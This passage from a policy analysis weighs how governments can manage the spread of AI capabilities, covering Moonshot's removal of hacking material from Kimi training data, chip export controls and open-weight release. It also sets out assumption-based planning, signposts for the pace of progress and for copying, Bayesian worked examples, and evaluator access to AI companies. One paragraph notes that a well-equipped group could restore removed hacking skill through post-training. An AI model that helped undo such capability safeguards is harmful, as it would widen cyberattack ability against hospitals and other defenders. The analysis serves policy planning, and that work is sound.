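Moonshot tried to keep the benefits of openness without spreading new hacking skills. It said it did not want to publish weights for Kimi K3.1 Pro that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot removed material about hacking from the model's training data and reinforcement learning exercises but kept general programming.

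The finished model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal hacking benchmark, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without these measures. Its failure rate was twice as high, but it still did better than its predecessor. Much of its remaining hacking ability probably comes from general programming ability, since a model that understands code well can also find mistakes in it. Removing data may therefore reduce hacking ability less as models become more capable overall.

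This method is harder to undo than training a model to refuse, because a user has to teach the missing skill instead of unlocking one the model already has, but a well-equipped group might manage that. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Zhipu's statement that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains came from post-training. If post-training can add that much hacking ability to one open model, it can probably restore a similar amount to another.

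Zhipu's two-week delay and Moonshot's filtering weaken the assumption that Chinese developers will publish everything they build. In October, Beijing also proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of tools that find vulnerabilities. If the final rules treat publishing weights as an export, open models could fall further behind in hacking even if Chinese laboratories do not.

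The value of resilience depends less on how fast AI progresses or how easily breakthroughs can be copied. Repaired software and tested backups protect a hospital against ordinary criminals, foreign governments and runaway AI agents, whether attackers' models are six months or two years behind the frontier. If copying proves harder than expected, the hospital has bought some protection earlier than it needed to. Fast progress is the more serious risk, because institutions that take a year to replace a system cannot keep up with attackers whose tools improve every few months. Resilience therefore works best alongside policies that delay attackers.

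### How the policies compare

The table below gives a judgment on whether each policy would achieve its main purpose under each pair of assumptions. Progress is fast if capability grows a lot during a delay of a few months. Copying is easy if followers match a breakthrough within months.

| Policy | Fast progress, hard copying | Fast progress, easy copying | Slow progress, hard copying | Slow progress, easy copying | Holds up in most cases? |
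|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Yes | Partly: they limit large training runs and the number of copies | Partly: until China has enough chips of its own | No | Only in part |
| Protection of outputs, weights and methods | Yes | Partly: it stops theft and distillation but not rediscovery | Partly: secrets last but are worth less | No, except to keep weights from criminals | Only in part |
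| Restricted release | Yes: defenders have a long time to prepare | Yes, if defenders start at once | Yes, for the few dangerous skills | No: equivalents soon appear | Yes |
| Open release and resilience | Resilience only | Resilience, with open release only of skills already available | Both, after safety tests | Both | Resilience does, open release does not |

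## How analysts can test the assumptions

A government that chose a policy because breakthroughs looked hard to copy, or because progress looked fast, needs to know when that stops being true. Analysts can help by stating each assumption as a claim that evidence could contradict and deciding in advance what evidence would make them reconsider the policy.

Much of this procedure comes from assumption-based planning, which Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed for the US Army because its earlier method, extrapolating current trends, worked badly in uncertain times. Planners list the assumptions that matter to a plan, ask what could plausibly break each one within the plan's lifetime, and choose signposts. They then plan shaping actions, which are meant to keep an assumption true, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. In Dewar's dinner example, repairing an unreliable car is a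 shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's is a hedging action. If planners assume that copying is hard, chip controls are a shaping action and better hospital security is a hedging action.

An example from Dewar and colleagues shows how early a good signpost can appear. Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar gas platform that would pay off only if gas prices stayed high. European countries informally limited the Soviet Union to 35% of their oil and gas markets, and Shell feared that better relations would end the limit. Its planners reasoned that economic reform in Moscow would have to come first, and they identified people who might lead it, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Agenbegyan. Gorbachev made Agenbegyan his chief economic adviser in 1985, which gave Shell a warning while the limit was still in place.

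A second RAND method, robust decision-making, is designed for deep uncertainty. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) defines this as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties cannot agree on, how the world works, how likely different outcomes are, or how to value them. Analysts use computers to test each strategy in hundreds to millions of plausible futures and look for one that does reasonably well in most of them, even if it is not the best in any single forecast. Such strategies usually change as new information arrives, so they need signposts too.

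### Writing a claim that can fail

The claim that "copying is hard" is too vague to disprove because it doesn't specify which capability would be copied, by whom, or by when. The table uses invented dates and numbers to turn it into a testable claim about a single policy.

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Write a dated, measurable claim | Before 1 July 2027, nobody will publish the weights of a model that matches a withheld model on a fixed set of private hacking tasks |
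| Name the policy that depends on it | Giving only selected defenders access to the withheld model until July |
| Choose a signpost and a threshold | An open-weight model reaches half the withheld model's success rate before 1 April |
| Assign a probability | 60% that the claim will hold |
| Set a schedule for updates | Every three months, and within a week of any major open release |

The signpost has to come early enough for officials to act on it. Here, a warning in late March would leave three months to bring more defenders into the programme. If officials would keep the restriction whatever happened, the claim is not worth monitoring.

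Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) that yearly updates will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold between yearly reviews but only 1.8-fold between quarterly ones.

Sarma and colleagues, who also work at RAND, suggest revisiting plans that assume slow progress once AI can complete multiweek software projects alone, or once AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. The first milestone may be close, since the best models can already finish some tasks that take a person a week. But Sarma and colleagues warn against having a milestone trigger a policy automatically. AI systems have passed professional examinations and scored near the maximum on difficult benchmarks, but no single milestone changed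 policy dramatically, partly because people disagreed at the time about what the results meant.

A threshold can still commit officials to a review by a fixed date. The review does little harm if the alarm is false, and the commitment makes an unwelcome result harder to ignore. Someone also has to decide whether the threshold has been crossed. Cotra thinks Anthropic has probably crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, but in the statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said only that the company would report in the coming weeks on where it stood. Naming an outside judge and a deadline in advance would avoid this delay.

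### Signposts for pace

The thresholds below are illustrations, chosen to be clearly different from the values reported in 2026.

| Signpost | Assumption it tests | Result that would prompt a review |
|---|---|---|
| Trend on unsaturated tests | Progress continues at about 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index | A gain below 7 or above 21 points in 12 months |
| Measured research speed-up | Progress at leading companies stays at about twice its earlier pace | An outside estimate above three times the earlier pace |
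| Lag on private tests | Followers need at least six months | A lag below six months in two successive quarters |
| Independent rediscovery | Secret methods stay secret for at least a year | Two followers find equivalents within six months |
| Follower compute | A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese one | A ratio below two to one |

Test scores are the easiest signpost to follow, but Sarma and colleagues say that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. They recommend tests that add new questions every month, generate questions during the test, or keep the answers under strict control. New questions make cheating harder but can change the test's difficulty, so testers should run some of the same models on the old and new versions.

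Measuring research speed directly would give earlier warning than test scores, but METR's randomised trials have become unreliable because some developers refuse to work without AI. One told METR (2026) that doing so was like walking across a city after getting used to Uber. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, which might persuade more people to follow the rules.

Code output is much easier to measure, but it is a weak measure of research progress. Anthropic's developers were producing eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before coding agents arrived. The company called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Work that AI cannot speed up can also limit code output, as Thomas Kwa of METR notes. If coding took half of researchers' time,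 for example, speeding it up could at most double their output, so an eightfold rise in code would mean that each unit of research now involves much more code.

Several individually weak measures can be more informative together. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14, including how researchers spend their time, how companies divide their compute, and how much of the research budget goes to capital instead of staff. If researchers spent less time writing code, that alone would be weak evidence of automation, because they might be in more meetings. If headcount also fell while progress held steady, automation would be a better explanation than hiring.

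### Signposts for copying

The lag on private tests is the most direct evidence of how quickly followers catch up, but estimates of that lag for a single model have ranged from two to eight months, depending on the test. An analyst should therefore choose the test, the follower and the starting date before the next release. Private tests also do not stay private forever, because anyone who runs the questions through a company's service gives the company a chance to see them.

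Independent rediscovery is better evidence about secrecy, because it shows that a follower could succeed without the leader's weights or outputs. However, independence is hard to prove when staff change employers, rumours spread, and everyone learns from an announcement that the problem can be solved. The public record is also biased. Laboratories seldom report failed attempts to reproduce a method, which makes copying look easier than it is, but they may also keep a success to themselves, as DeepMind did for a year with Gopher, which has the opposite effect.

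Followers need chips before they can train a large model, so growth in their compute can give early warning of a new one. Sarma and colleagues rate compute trends among the more robust signals for forecasting AI, but note that compute alone is not enough to produce a capability. Estimates of a Chinese company's compute are less reliable than the general trend, because they may miss smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. Even an accurate total doesn't show how many chips are serving customers and how many are available for research.

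Dewar and colleagues suggest that one signpost can trigger monitoring of another. For instance, a sharp rise in one company's compute could prompt a government to start testing that company's models every month. This takes fewer resources than watching every developer closely all the time.

### A worked decision

The following example uses invented numbers. A government has to put its effort into either secrecy or resilience. Secrecy pays 10 if copying is hard and 2 if it is easy. Resilience pays 5 if copying is hard and 7 if it is easy. If p is the probability that copying is hard, the two policies have the same expected payoff when

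10p + 2(1 − p) = 5p + 7(1 − p)

which gives p = 0.5. Secrecy is the better choice above 50% and resilience below it. Officials who put the chance at 60% and 90% can therefore agree on a policy without settling their disagreement.

Suppose the government starts at 60% and chooses secrecy. It decides to watch for six months to see whether a follower copies a recent breakthrough. Its analysts judge in advance that such a fast copy is 30% likely if copying is hard and 70% likely if it is easy. If a fast copy then appears, the probability that copying is hard falls to

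(0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7) ≈ 39%

| Policy | Expected payoff at 60% | Expected payoff at 39% |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| Resilience | 5.8 | 6.2 |

The government should now choose resilience, provided that the losses from switching are smaller than the 1.1 gain. This result depends on how strongly the analysts think a fast copy counts as evidence. If they had put the chances at 40% and 60%, the probability would have fallen to exactly 50%, and the policies would have been equally good.

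If six months pass without anyone copying the breakthrough, the probability that copying is hard rises to 78%, and secrecy becomes the clearer choice. An analyst who updates only when something dramatic happens would miss this and gradually come to overestimate how easy copying is.

Analysts can use the same numbers to calculate how much the evidence is worth. A fast copy has a 46% chance of appearing. A government that waits to see whether one appears, and responds accordingly, has an expected payoff of 7.3, compared with 6.8 if it commits to secrecy from the start. Waiting is therefore worth 0.5, minus any loss from the delay. Knowing for certain whether copying is hard would be worth 2.0, which is a reason to pay for better evidence.

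Lempert and colleagues would also look for a policy that depends less on the probability that copying is hard. Suppose the government could divide its effort between secrecy and resilience, for a payoff of 7 if copying is hard and 6 if it is easy. This mixed policy would never fall more than 3 short of the best choice, whereas secrecy or resilience alone could fall 5 short. It has the highest expected payoff when the probability that copying is hard is between 33% and 57%. At 60%, its expected payoff is only 0.2 lower than that of secrecy, a small loss if officials do not trust their estimate.

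### How the test can go wrong

Much of the evidence comes from people who have a stake in the answer. Holland Michel recommends asking who benefits from an assumption and whether those people represent everyone it affects. In the worked example, suppose a company that wants tighter export controls would report widespread copying 90% of the time if copying were easy and 80% if it were hard. Its report should lower the probability that copying is hard only from 60% to 57%, because the company would probably have reported the same thing either way. An admission against a company's interest deserves more weight.

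A stake in the result can also affect the test itself. Sarma and colleagues describe how OpenAI funded the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems did not learn this until the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered in a public ranking was specially tuned and differed substantially from the one people could download. An analyst should check who paid for a test, who saw the answers, and whether the tested model is the one released.

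An analyst who chooses a measure after seeing the results can support almost any conclusion. If they check 20 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of showing a false change, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. In August 2026, IFP noted that Anthropic's benchmarking suggested a new, faster trend, while Epoch AI's showed no recent speed-up. Anyone who had not already chosen an index could have picked the one that supported their view.

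Analysts can also mistake a single event for a trend. Dewar and colleagues asked what would show that the United Nations was replacing the United States as the world's policeman. They concluded that neither one intervention nor three in the next four conflicts would be a clear sign. Analysts should collect cases for and against a trend and decide beforehand how many they need. In the worked example, a second fast copy would lower the 39% to about 22%, but only if it was independent of the first. If both followers had distilled the same model, the second copy would add little evidence.

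A policy can change the evidence that people later use to judge it. Suppose followers are seven months behind the leader and hold their models back for one month before release, while the leader holds its own back for three. The lag measured from release dates is then five months. If the leader becomes more secretive and extends its delay to six months, the measured lag falls to two months, even if followers are no closer. Officials could then wrongly conclude that secrecy had failed.

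Forecasts have a similar effect. Sarma and colleagues point out that Moore's Law, originally an observation about progress in chips, became a target that companies worked to meet. A warning that China is about to catch up might prompt enough investment to keep the United States ahead, and then look like a mistake. Before each policy begins, analysts should therefore write down what they expect to see with it and without it.

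### Who can see the evidence

The evidence for testing these assumptions is scattered among several groups. The public can test released models but not the ones companies are using for research. Each company knows its own rate of progress but can only estimate its rivals'. Outside evaluators see only what companies agree to show them. A government can combine export records, confidential tests and intelligence, but it needs people who can interpret them.

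Outside reviewers' access to AI companies has improved. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an assessment that drew on the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. Outside review can also correct a company's account. In May 2026 METR judged that Anthropic's analysis of the risks from automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before being fully automated.

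Giving evaluators access does not guarantee that others can check their findings. After Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's later study, METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgment more than is ideal, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes would see more than METR did, but could face the same restrictions on what they publish. Signposts agreed in advance would help, because an evaluator could announce whether a company had crossed a published threshold without revealing the methods behind the company's progress.

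Regular reporting would cover the time between such studies. IFP wants companies to publish how much research they delegate to AI, how they divide their compute, and how their internal models compare with public ones. It thinks the commercial risks are manageable, though McCandlish's reasons for the redactions would also apply to some of these details. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report sensitive measures confidentially to governments, possibly for publication as industry-wide totals. But with only three or four leading companies, each could subtract its own figure from the total and learn a good deal about the others.

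IFP would leave most of this reporting voluntary and have Congress require disclosure about risk management instead. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require confidential reports on catastrophic risks from models that companies use internally. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would require reports on internal models that have shown they can materially accelerate AI research "when unprompted". That wording may not cover the acceleration METR found at Anthropic, which came mainly from people using AI as an assistant. Requiring companies to report measured speed-up, whatever its cause, would be more useful for testing assumptions about pace.

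Better government testing would make analysts less dependent on companies' own figures. IFP recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, with government staff working inside frontier companies and a direct line to a senior official. It also wants CAISI to contract with these companies to support their safety research. This could give CAISI better information, but CAISI may hesitate to criticise companies whose cooperation it relies on. It would be more credible if separate staff did the testing and published their methods in advance.

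None of these measures would reveal much about unreleased models in China. IFP therefore wants American intelligence agencies to form a joint team on Chinese technology, give its analysts access to all relevant raw intelligence, and hire outside AI specialists. Intelligence may be the only way to detect a hidden data centre or a secret model before its release. But it is the evidence outsiders are least able to check, and a rival can plant false signs of strength or weakness. Dewar and colleagues therefore prefer signposts that are hard to fake. A large data centre's electricity use is harder to disguise than a benchmark score, though it doesn't show what the chips are doing.
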